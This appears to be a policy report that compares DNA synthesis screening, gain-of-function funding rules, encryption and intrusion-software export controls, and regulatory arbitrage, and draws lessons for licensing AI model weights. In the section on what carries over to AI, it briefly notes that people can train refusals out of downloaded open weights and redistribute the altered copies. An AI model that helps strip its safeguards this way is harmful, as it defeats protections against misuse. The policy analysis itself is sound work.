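If 80% of suppliers screen their orders, a buyer who chooses a supplier at random has an 80% chance of being checked, but one who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid checks entirely. Coverage of 80% can therefore give very little protection against the people screening is meant to stop. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. They include that more than 80% of suppliers screen and that outsiders cannot easily tell which suppliers might let an order through, and the first of these goals depends heavily on the second.

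A supplier that doesn't screen orders also puts pressure on those that do, because it can be cheaper and faster. Gammack, whose own company makes synthetic DNA, writes that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. Many suppliers follow a common procedure through an industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, but it is voluntary, and Gammack calls it largely an honour system.

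He therefore wants a law, as do other manufacturers. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA companies in signing an open letter, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers have a commercial motive, since a law would make their rivals pay a cost that they already pay. This motive also makes such a law easier to enforce, because companies that comply have a reason to report those that don't.

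#### The law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces US screening from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a condition of federal research funding under President Biden. President Trump overturned that arrangement by executive order in May 2025 and told officials to replace it. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the order's deadline, and takes full effect in October 2027.

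The new US policy on DNA screening is much firmer than its predecessor. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, and those suppliers must use screening software that NIST has verified. NIST will test both the software and the suppliers, whereas earlier rules relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from new federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole university.

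The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. They must refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

These controls do not cover private buyers. A company that takes no federal money can buy from any supplier, and a supplier with only private customers does not have to screen. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would go further. The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) says the Senate bill would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen both orders and customers. Gammack also supports a California bill but warns that customers could easily get around rules that differ from state to state.

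The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, but the proposal is not binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. EU law already requires a licence to export listed genetic material from the EU, but it does not require suppliers to check orders from customers within the EU. The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024.

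American rules may have some effect in both places. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that conditions on access to the American market could spread screening abroad without a treaty. A European supplier that wants American universities as customers will have to be certified, but one that sells only to private buyers elsewhere will not.

There are no public figures on how many attacks screening has prevented, and there may never be, because a refused order could have come from an attacker or from a scientist who filled in the form badly. Joshua and colleagues, who support screening, expect advances in AI and biotechnology to weaken it unless the methods keep improving. They say they are willing to make it a lower priority if it stops working.

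### Limits on funding for risky pathogen research

Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen in ways that can make it more dangerous, for example by helping it spread. Scientists do it to predict how a virus may evolve or to design vaccines. Governments worry about accidents and misuse, and the United States has acted mainly through its funding of the research.

In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers with existing grants or private money to pause voluntarily. The pause affected about twenty projects, and roughly half later received exemptions. Case-by-case review replaced the pause in December 2017.

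The pause stopped some research at American universities but had much less effect on work abroad. EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, passed part of a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. In 2016 NIH staff asked whether the work fell under the pause. They decided that it did not, on condition that EcoHealth stop and report if an altered virus grew much better than the original. NIH told Congress in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report a relevant result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. However COVID-19 began, NIH was relying on a grantee's reports about a laboratory that it had no power to inspect.

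The Wuhan work began before the pause, so it does not show that the pause drove research out of the United States. Evidence that the pause had this effect is limited, partly because governments keep no common register of pathogen research. A project that lost American money and continued with foreign money would not appear in American records.

The executive order of May 2025 required agencies to end support for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. It also suspended such work in the United States until a new policy was ready. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the notices of May and June 2025 that put the order into effect.

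The full policy followed on 20 July 2026. It bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere, and for any life sciences research in a country of concern (United States Government, 2026). Before funding a risky project elsewhere abroad, an agency must judge whether the project's oversight meets American standards. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, the rules are likely to affect foreign partners, transfers of materials and staff changes after an award, as well as direct payments to foreign laboratories. That would close part of the gap that the EcoHealth grant exposed.

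Researchers first classify their own projects, and a government review body may audit up to a quarter of their declarations that a project poses no such risk. Universities that take federal money must also report risky work funded by others. Laboratories without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures, although refusing may affect their chances of getting it later.

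Some scientists think the policy goes too far. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology considers the categories so broad that stopping all the research they cover would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training.

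Cutting off a foreign laboratory's funding also leaves the United States with very little influence over it. While the United States funds the laboratory, it can demand reports and set conditions. Once it stops, it has no responsibility for what the laboratory does, and if the laboratory finds another funder, the work may continue with less outside scrutiny.

### What carries over to AI

Controls on biological materials are much more effective because the materials are hard to work with. Someone who obtains a pathogen or a piece of DNA still needs practical skill and a suitable laboratory, and living material can die or become contaminated. Even a control that stops only some attempts can therefore cause long delays. Model weights, by contrast, can be copied perfectly at almost no cost. Running a large model takes expensive hardware, but an attacker can rent it, and the model may supply some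 of the skill the attacker lacks. A partial control on weights is therefore less useful than an equally leaky control on pathogens.

A few companies make most synthetic DNA, and a few provide the chips and data centres for training frontier models, so in both cases a government can reach much of the market through a small number of firms. But a DNA order includes the sequence, which software can compare with a list of known hazards, while an order for training compute contains nothing comparable to check. A screened DNA order is also a single delivery, whereas a buyer can use the same chips to train one model after another.

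DNA screening is a closer match for hosted models than for open-weight ones, because every request to a hosted model goes through the provider, which can check it, refuse it, identify the customer and report a suspicious pattern. An open-weight model is more like a benchtop synthesiser with no screening software. The American approach to those machines is to build the refusal into the device. That suits hardware that customers cannot easily copy or redesign, but people who download weights can train the refusals out of them and pass on the altered copy.

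A lax supplier is a worse problem in AI than in DNA synthesis. A DNA company that skips screening fills one order at a time, and a regulator can end the supply by closing the company. Once a laboratory publishes dangerous weights, anyone can download them, and closing the laboratory doesn't recover the copies.

Research funding gives a government less control over AI than over biology. The American government can set terms for biologists because it pays for so much of their work. Frontier AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so conditions on research grants would not bind them.

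The Soviet case is too pessimistic a guide in one respect, because a secret weapons programme can stay hidden for years but an open release of weights is public. Under the example rule, the government would usually know at once that somebody had released a model, though it might need weeks of testing to learn whether the model was over the threshold. Hidden training is harder to detect, since a model can improve, as GLM-5.3 did, without a large new training run for inspectors to find.

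Governments have also had more time to revise biological rules than they will have for AI rules. The United States overturned its DNA screening framework in May 2025, and the replacement will not be fully in force until October 2027, 29 months later. At the lags measured in 2026, open-weight developers could catch up with the best closed models of the day at least three times in that period.

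## How controls on encryption and hacking tools have held

Encryption software and hacking tools can be copied as easily as model weights, so they are a closer comparison than the materials biologists order. Governments have tried to require licenses for this software, with mixed results, and to punish people who misuse it or sell it to abusers.

### American export controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War almost all its buyers were military, so the United States put it on the munitions list alongside weapons. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) reports that each export needed its own licence, which had to name the final customer and could take months to obtain. Officials could refuse a licence even if the buyer could easily get a similar product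 elsewhere.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had also hoped for legal limits on cryptographic research, but an academic committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send the agency their papers. The agency was left with export rules, which also restrained the American market. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Building a version with stronger encryption for domestic customers was expensive and made it clear to foreign customers that theirs was weaker. Many companies therefore sold the same weak product to everybody.

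The main measure of encryption strength was key length in bits, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In 1992 the government agreed to quickly approve certain products with keys of up to 40 bits, which allow about a trillion possibilities. A personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. The government's own standard for sensitive unclassified data used 56-bit keys, which allow about 65,000 times as many possibilities.

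#### Pretty Good Privacy

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program whose keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. A friend put it on the internet in 1991, and it spread around the world. Zimmermann was under investigation from 1993, according to The Independent, but prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him (IEEE, *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation*, 1996). They gave no reason, though one prosecutor stressed that the law had not changed, according to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*.

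MIT Press also published PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book. It chose a typeface that a computer could scan easily. The government did not challenge the book, although it still claimed the power to license the same text in electronic form.

#### The loosening of 1996 to 2000

In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems with key recovery, a way for the government to obtain the keys. By the time the government relaxed the 56-bit rules further in 1998, customers wanted 128-bit encryption.

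The United States also tried to maintain encryption controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 states that agree on common export lists. In 1998 the members agreed to leave mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits uncontrolled, which implied controls on stronger ones. But each member applies the list at its own discretion, and European governments soon set their own policies, partly because they had learned that an American-led surveillance network was intercepting commercial communications.

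In September 1999, with a bill to loosen the controls heading for a vote in the House of Representatives, the administration gave in and agreed to loosen them itself. From January 2000, companies could export retail products of any key length after a single government review, and people who published source code generally only had to notify the government. The government kept some power over large sellers. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists review before sale, reporting after export, and licences for strong encryption going to foreign governments and armed forces.

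Diffie and Landau attribute the collapse mainly to the internet, which created commercial demand for encryption, and partly to open-source software. The rules were designed for finished products from manufacturers that officials could identify and hold to account. They had little effect on programs that volunteers in many countries wrote together.

### Whether the controls failed or bought time

There is a good case that the controls failed. From 1991, anyone who wanted strong encryption could get PGP, and foreign companies filled the gap that American ones left. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found that development abroad was spreading to additional countries. According to *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016), the 1999 study counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United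 States.

However, the number of products is a poor measure of how many people used them. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser or email program, and American companies made much of that software. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. Even in 1999, the Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* called export controls "the most powerful obstacle" to the spread of encryption. Campaigners had reason to stress the harm, but companies were still shipping weakened products at the time.

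The controls were probably responsible for only part of the delay. Diffie and Landau also blame the difficulty of building encryption into communication systems and its limited benefit until almost everyone has it. Encryption remained uncommon long after the rules changed, and the share of pages loaded in Firefox that were encrypted didn't reach half until early 2017. The controls seem to have held back strong encryption in mass products for several years in the 1990s and done almost nothing to stop a determined individual.

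The NSA still gained from low average use of encryption, whatever PGP's users did. When few messages are encrypted, encryption marks a message as worth recording, and when many are, even weak encryption can overwhelm the people collecting them. The example rule, however, is aimed at a small number of capable attackers, who are much like the people who went looking for PGP. A control that reached 95% of users could have served the NSA well, but a rule with the same reach could still fail to stop the attackers who matter most.

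The delay also did harm that outlasted the policy. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the deliberately weak keys of the 1990s, which left their visitors exposed to attack.

### The Bernstein case and code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed an export licence for both, but later dropped the requirement for the paper. Bernstein sued under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

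In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, to express ideas precisely and let colleagues check them. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code could make a computer do, but the majority held that speech does not lose its protection because it also has a function. The majority gave no opinion on object code, the machine instructions that a computer produces from source code before running it.

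The Ninth Circuit treated the licence as a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts rarely accept. Officials could refuse whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which gave them "boundless discretion". They had 90 days to decide, but they could avoid the deadline by referring an application to the President, and no court could review a refusal. The government did not claim that publishing Snuffle would cause the direct and immediate harm to the nation that might have justified a restraint.

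Snuffle was also a protest against rules that controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which are common building blocks with many other uses. Bernstein's source code, which took up fewer than four printed pages, turned a hash function into an encryption system. A rule on weights has a similar weakness if brief further training can turn a permitted model into a forbidden one.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the new export rules came out first and the rehearing never took place. The most famous ruling on code as speech is therefore not binding precedent. In 2000 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held that all source code is protected because programmers can use it to exchange ideas. A year later the Second Circuit treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban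 was aimed at what the program made a computer do.

#### The Third Circuit's narrower test

In February 2026 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, reconsidered these cases in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, which concerned files that let a 3D printer make a gun. New Jersey had made it a crime to distribute such files to residents without a manufacturer's licence. The court held that the First Amendment covers code only when someone uses it to express or communicate ideas, and that the person claiming protection has to show this. It said judges should consider the type of code, its purpose, who is communicating with whom, how the recipient uses the code, and what it communicates, if anything. The court added that laws against distributing destructive viruses or ransomware are not automatically unconstitutional.

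Defense Distributed, the publisher of the gun files, lost because its complaint did not explain what the files were or how people used them. The court did not rule that the files lacked protection. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that the decision improves technology companies' chances, since it confirms that code can qualify for protection.

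Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that appeals courts now disagree about when code is speech. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey at first declined to respond. The Court then asked for a response, which usually means at least one justice is interested, and New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November 2026. The docket lists no decision yet.

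#### How the argument applies to weights

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that Bernstein's reasoning does not extend to weights. Programmers can learn how a program works by reading its source code, but even a skilled engineer cannot understand a model by reading its billions of numbers. People distribute weights mainly so that a computer can run them, which makes weights more like object code. Rozenshtein allows for exceptions, such as publishing weights to protest regulation, but even then the government could prevail if its interest were important and the restriction no broader than necessary.

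The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, takes the opposite view. It says that code is still speech and that freedom of expression requires access to AI models.

Rozenshtein has the better argument about most downloads, since most people who download weights want to use the model. The argument is weaker for researchers who study the weights themselves to learn how a model works, because they may use them much as cryptographers used Snuffle. Under the Third Circuit's test, a developer could present evidence of such use, and a court would have to weigh it. A developer's papers and training code have much stronger protection, so a licence requirement that also covered them would be easier to challenge in court.

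### The international control on intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members, by then 41 states, added an entry on "intrusion software" to their export list. European companies had been selling surveillance tools to governments that used them against dissidents. The entry defined intrusion software, roughly, as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections to take data or take control. It covered the products used to create, deliver or operate such software and the technology needed to develop it, but not the software itself.

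Security researchers objected mainly to the control on technology for developing intrusion software. To convince a company that its product has a dangerous flaw, a researcher often has to show that an attack on it would work, and that explanation could count as controlled technology. The researcher could then need a licence to share it with a company abroad, or even with a foreign colleague in the same office. Waiting for the licence would leave users exposed for longer.

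The United States published its proposed version in May 2015. It would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with a policy of refusing licences for some of the most sensitive items. Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences just to discuss security flaws with its own staff and outsiders. The same year, Hewlett-Packard stopped sponsoring a hacking contest in Tokyo, citing the legal difficulty of moving the results across borders. After receiving more than 250 comments, most of them critical, the American government withdrew the proposal and set out to renegotiate with the other members.

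In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to report flaws or respond to attacks, and they narrowed the control on software to tools that command intrusion software. The United States issued its own rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement, and the rule took effect in March 2022. It allows most exports without a licence, but generally requires one for sales to government buyers in countries such as China and Russia, and whenever the exporter has reason to know that the customer will break into systems without permission.

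Some member states have chosen to enforce the control against spyware companies based there. Italy withdrew the general export licence of the surveillance company Hacking Team in 2016, so the company had to apply separately for each sale outside the European Union. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. Israel, home of the best-known spyware company, NSO Group, is not a member, and its defence ministry approved NSO's sales.

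The Wassenaar lists also exempt software in the public domain, so the control has never applied to the many hacking tools that anyone can download for free. An essay in the Harvard Law Review describes the similar exemption in American export rules as putting First Amendment values into regulation. In the 1990s the government had to exclude encryption from that exemption before it could require export licenses for published code, and it would have to do the same for published weights.

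### Punishing attackers and sellers

A government can punish the misuse of a tool instead of restricting the tool itself. The Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty from 2001, commits its roughly 80 members to make computer break-ins a crime, preserve electronic evidence for one another and extradite suspects or consider prosecuting them at home. It also requires members to criminalise the distribution of hacking tools, but only tools designed mainly for crime and distributed with criminal intent, and it excludes authorised testing. These limits avoid most of the problems that the Wassenaar entry caused researchers. The provision on tools would be hard to apply to an open-weight developer, whose model has many lawful uses and who may not know who will download it.

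Russia and China never joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. Russia instead promoted a United Nations cybercrime convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. More than 60 states, including Russia and China, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but it needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Human rights groups and technology companies warn that governments could use it to demand data about their critics and that it protects security researchers poorly. It also would not guarantee access to suspects, because a state can still refuse to extradite its own citizens.

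#### Whether offenders in uncooperative states were reached

Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens, so foreign prosecutors mostly wait for suspects to travel. American agents caught the payment card thief Roman Seleznev in the Maldives in 2014, and a court sentenced him to 27 years in prison. In 2021, Switzerland arrested Vladislav Klyushin, who had traded on stolen company reports, and sent him to the United States. Both men returned to Russia in a prisoner exchange in August 2024. The United States charged Maksim Yakubets in 2019 with leading a large bank fraud group, but he stayed in Russia and remains free despite a $5 million reward.

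Governments have occasionally cooperated on cybercrime. In January 2022 Russia arrested suspected members of the ransomware group REvil at the United States' request. Weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and the two governments soon stopped talking about cybercrime.

Police have had more success against the infrastructure offenders rely on. In February 2024, agencies from about ten countries seized servers belonging to LockBit, then the most active ransomware group. The group was back online within days but never regained its former position. Police later named its alleged leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, who is still at large. The cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis estimated that ransom payments to all groups fell by about 35% in 2024. The seizure may have contributed, though victims were also becoming less willing to pay.

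#### Sanctions on spyware companies

Governments can put pressure on spyware companies more easily than on criminals because the companies need banks, suppliers and paying customers. In November 2021 the United States put the spyware company NSO on a trade blacklist, which cut it off from American technology, and its finances deteriorated quickly. In March 2024 the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on the founder of Intellexa, another spyware group, and on several of its companies. Researchers saw activity linked to Intellexa's Predator spyware fall after the sanctions, then recover within months. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three people connected with the group.

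The record suggests that sanctions can weaken a company for as long as the government keeps up the pressure, but they don't remove its product from the market. NSO survived and found new American investors in 2025.

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to agree on how governments and companies should handle commercial hacking tools. More than twenty states backed a code of practice for governments in April 2025. The code is voluntary and carries no penalties, and Israel was not among its initial supporters. It may influence what the participating governments buy, and governments are the industry's main customers.

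### What these cases imply for weights

Once the encryption program PGP was published, the American government could no longer control existing copies, and the same is true of published model weights. But PGP ran on an ordinary home computer and remained useful for years, whereas the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware and can fall behind the most advanced models within months. A government that fails to stop one release can therefore gain something by controlling the next.

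Large companies obeyed the encryption rules even while individuals ignored them. Cloud companies and download sites are likely to obey AI rules too, because they have offices, contracts and customers to lose. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only affects who can use it easily. Making encryption harder to use gave governments years of easier surveillance. The same approach would help less with a cyberattack model, because a capable attacker will put up with some inconvenience.

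Companies comply with a rule only while it lasts, and their opposition helped end the encryption export limits once online commerce needed strong encryption. The 2015 proposal failed because it would have slowed the people who repair software. A testing rule that keeps a model from defenders would probably meet the same opposition. The Wassenaar members took four years to add exemptions for defensive work, but a government writing the example rule could include them from the start.

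American speech law probably allows Congress to require a licence to publish weights, but it affects how Congress should write the requirement. The Bernstein judges objected to vague criteria, open-ended delay and the lack of judicial review. The example rule could meet those objections with a published test and a pass mark, a fixed deadline for the government's decision, and a quick appeal to a court. It should also exempt papers and source code. With these limits, the rule would have a reasonable chance of being upheld, even by a court that treated weights as speech.

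## Setting rules that developers follow rather than leave

When a government tightens its AI rules, a developer can comply, stop selling in that country, or move the regulated activity somewhere with looser rules. Developers often warn governments that they may move while a bill is still under debate. Whether a developer would actually do so depends on what it would lose by moving and whether the move would free it from the rule.

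### The game between state and firm

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe regulatory arbitrage as a three-step game in *AI regulation*. First, the state regulates conduct on its own territory, where it has police, inspectors and good information. The firm then adapts its product, withdraws from the market or evades the rule, which here means moving an activity to a country with laxer rules while still hoping to supply its old customers. Finally, the state either tolerates the evasion or extends its rule across borders, and the game can start again.

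Google used this kind of evasion for Google Books. It scanned the books in the United States, where the fair-use doctrine protected it, and let Europeans search the results. Google avoided liability in Europe because the copying that might have broken European copyright law had taken place elsewhere. The United States closed a similar gap in 2018. After a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give emails stored in European data centres to the FBI, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever they store it.

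The game can end with no rule, compliance, a mixture of compliance and evasion, or withdrawal. Evasion should be easy for AI developers, because a customs officer can stop a car at the border but not an answer from a hosted model. But Lancieri and colleagues think it is fairly rare, even among digital companies, partly because firms expect the state to respond by extending the rule. A believable threat to do so may keep firms in place even if the state never acts on it.

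The European Union went straight to the third step with its AI Act, which covers foreign providers. But the Act has a gap much like the one Google used. It requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it is unsettled whether that law covers training outside the Union. A developer therefore has a reason to train elsewhere and sell the model in Europe.

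### When one market's rules spread

Companies sometimes choose to follow one large market's rules everywhere, which is called the Brussels effect. When the EU required USB-C charging ports, Apple put them on new iPhones worldwide instead of making a separate European phone. Separately, other governments may copy the rules into their own law.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) divides a firm's choice into two decisions, the first of which is whether to stay in the market. A firm is more likely to stay if the market is large and if customers keep buying when compliance makes the product somewhat more expensive or worse. Competent regulators also help, because clear rules cost less to follow and firms can ignore rules that nobody enforces.

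A firm that stays then decides whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere. This decision matters only if the rule is stricter than other countries' rules and the firm sells in several countries. EU rules on chemicals spread because chemical companies trade worldwide, but EU rules on metals did not, because most metal companies sell within one region. The decision also depends on the cost of keeping two versions. Keeping both is expensive when compliance changes something early in development, such as a model's first large training run, and cheap when the firm can add a notice for European users at the end.

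On this basis Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of the AI Act to spread, especially its requirements on risk management and record-keeping. They thought some rules on general-purpose models might also spread, but probably not outright bans. Lancieri and colleagues, writing in 2025, doubt that AI will see a Brussels effect at all. They argue that governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security and will not let a foreign regulator set the terms. Siegmann and Anderljung may be right about what is profitable for firms, but that only matters while other governments leave firms free to act on it.

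### One model, two versions or withdrawal

Suppose a foreign developer has revenue of $1 billion a year, 20% of it from the market that introduces the rule. That is close to the EU's share of the world AI market, for which Siegmann and Anderljung give estimates of 15% to 22%. After paying to run the model for customers, the developer keeps half its revenue, which comes to $100 million a year from that market and $400 million from all others.

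Complying has a fixed yearly cost for tests, engineers and records. If the developer sells the compliant model worldwide, the extra safeguards drive away some customers in other markets, which costs it 5% of its earnings there, or $20 million. If it makes a separate version for the regulating market, it keeps those customers but pays $30 million to maintain two models. The table gives the developer's yearly earnings before development costs.

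| Fixed cost of compliance | One compliant model worldwide | Separate regional version | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $440 million | $430 million | $400 million |
| $80 million | $400 million | $390 million | $400 million |
| $120 million | $360 million | $350 million | $400 million |

The developer complies worldwide if the fixed cost is below $80 million and leaves the market if it is higher. The fixed cost doesn't affect whether it makes one model or two, because it pays that cost either way. If the safeguards would reduce its earnings elsewhere by more than $30 million, or 7.5%, it makes a regional version and the rule no longer affects the model it offers elsewhere. In that case, it leaves the market if the fixed cost exceeds $70 million.

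These limits allow quite a lot of regulation. The European Commission estimated that its original proposal would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and an earlier study for the Commission put the figure as high as 17%. If this developer spends $300 million a year on development, a 17% increase would add $51 million. The estimates are for systems used in areas such as hiring and medicine, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of testing a frontier model.

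A small country can require far less. If its market brings in 5% of the developer's revenue, then under the same assumptions the developer can spend just over $1 million on compliance before it would do better to leave. Such a country can require more if it copies a rule that the developer already follows elsewhere.

The example rule requires a government test before release, so its main burden on the developer is delay. Suppose the developer launches one new model a year and, at worst, has nothing else to sell during the test. A three-month test then costs it up to $25 million if it delays release only in the regulating market, but up to $125 million if it delays release everywhere. The developer will therefore release the model elsewhere first, which doesn't require a second version. For a rule about cyberattacks, early release abroad defeats much of the purpose, because an attacker can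 use the model against hospitals and banks in the regulating country.

The government could respond by refusing any model that its developer has already released untested somewhere else. The developer would then have to either delay the release everywhere or lose a market that provides a fifth of its yearly earnings, so it would accept a worldwide wait of up to a fifth of a year, or about 2.4 months. If an older model keeps bringing in half the usual earnings during the test, the limit rises to nearly five months. A government with a market of this size can therefore influence releases worldwide only if its test is quick.

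### What has happened in Europe since 2024

Developers have delayed models in Europe and made regional versions, but there is no clear case of one leaving because of AI safety rules.

Lancieri and colleagues report that Apple and Meta both withheld their latest AI models from Europe, citing its "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Meta mainly complained about data protection. It published the weights of its Llama models that can read images, but the licence excluded people and companies based in the EU. Europeans could still use products that others had built on the models. They could also get the weights from someone else if they ignored the licence, so withdrawing from a market after publishing weights mostly affects people who respect licences.

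Apple's dispute is about competition law. Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, reports Apple's claim that EU regulators rejected every proposal for bringing Siri AI, its new assistant, to iPhones and iPads. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to open themselves to rivals, which Apple says would endanger users' privacy. ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* reports that the launch excluded China and, in the EU, iPhones, iPads and watches. EU owners of Mac computers can use the assistant, according to iDNES.cz's *Chytřejší Siri s AI se v Evropě zatím odkládá*. The Act's platform duties cover Apple's phone and tablet systems but not its Mac system, so Apple withheld the assistant from roughly the products the rule covers. Apple blames the regulators, but iDNES.cz quotes a reply to Reuters saying the decision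 was Apple's alone. Customers' disappointment may also help Apple in the negotiations.

Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) summarises a broader count by Governance AI, which found that companies had delayed or blocked 11% of advanced language-model releases in Europe, compared with the United States, and attributed this to data protection rules. The figure combines late releases with missing ones, which are very different outcomes for a regulator. Delays can also have other causes. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports one delay, but developers also hold back powerful models for security reasons.

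These cases are weak evidence of how developers will respond to the EU's safety rules for models. The Commission's powers to inspect models, restrict access and impose fines began only on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Evidence of a Brussels effect for AI safety is also thin. The clearest precedent is EU data protection law. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding that 58% of popular websites offer American users two of the law's main rights, to have their data deleted and to take it elsewhere. Leading AI developers do apply their safety policies worldwide, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the AI Act's duties on models began to apply, so EU rules can explain little of this.

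### Whether developers relocate

Several of the leading developers are based in California, and the best-known warnings about relocation have come from there. In 2024 the state's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and undergo yearly audits. The state could have sued those that failed to comply. OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote it, replied that moving would achieve nothing, because the bill covered any company doing business in the state.

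Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Lancieri and colleagues attribute the veto to pressure from technology companies, which cited the international AI race. Newsom himself objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and size, regardless of how risky their uses were.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still had their headquarters in California when it took effect in January 2026. This shows at most that a modest safety law had not led them to leave. It does not prove that the earlier warnings were empty, because SB 53 is much lighter than SB 1047, with no required outside audits and fines capped at $1 million per violation. OpenAI had also promised the state's attorney general in October 2025 that it would stay, as part of a settlement over its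 corporate structure.

"Relocation" can mean several different moves, and each frees a developer from different rules.

| What moves | What the developer may escape | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Duties tied to where the company is registered | Duties tied to its customers, and orders against any subsidiary it leaves behind |
| Staff | Inspections and court orders at the old offices | Orders against founders who return or keep ties to the country |
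| Training | Rules on how developers make a model, such as copyright law | Rules on the finished model when it goes on sale |
| Release | Rules on models offered in that country | The rules of the developer's home state |

Training is probably the easiest part to move, since a developer can rent a data centre abroad and leave its staff where they are. A state can respond by tying its rule to the company. For example, new American rules will require data centres anywhere in the world to have an American licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to The Standard's *Singapore in damage control after Nvidia scandal exposes China loophole*.

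If the example rule applied to sales in the country, a developer could avoid it only by giving up that market. Applying the rule to companies registered there would instead give them a reason to register elsewhere.

### How China reached Manus in Singapore

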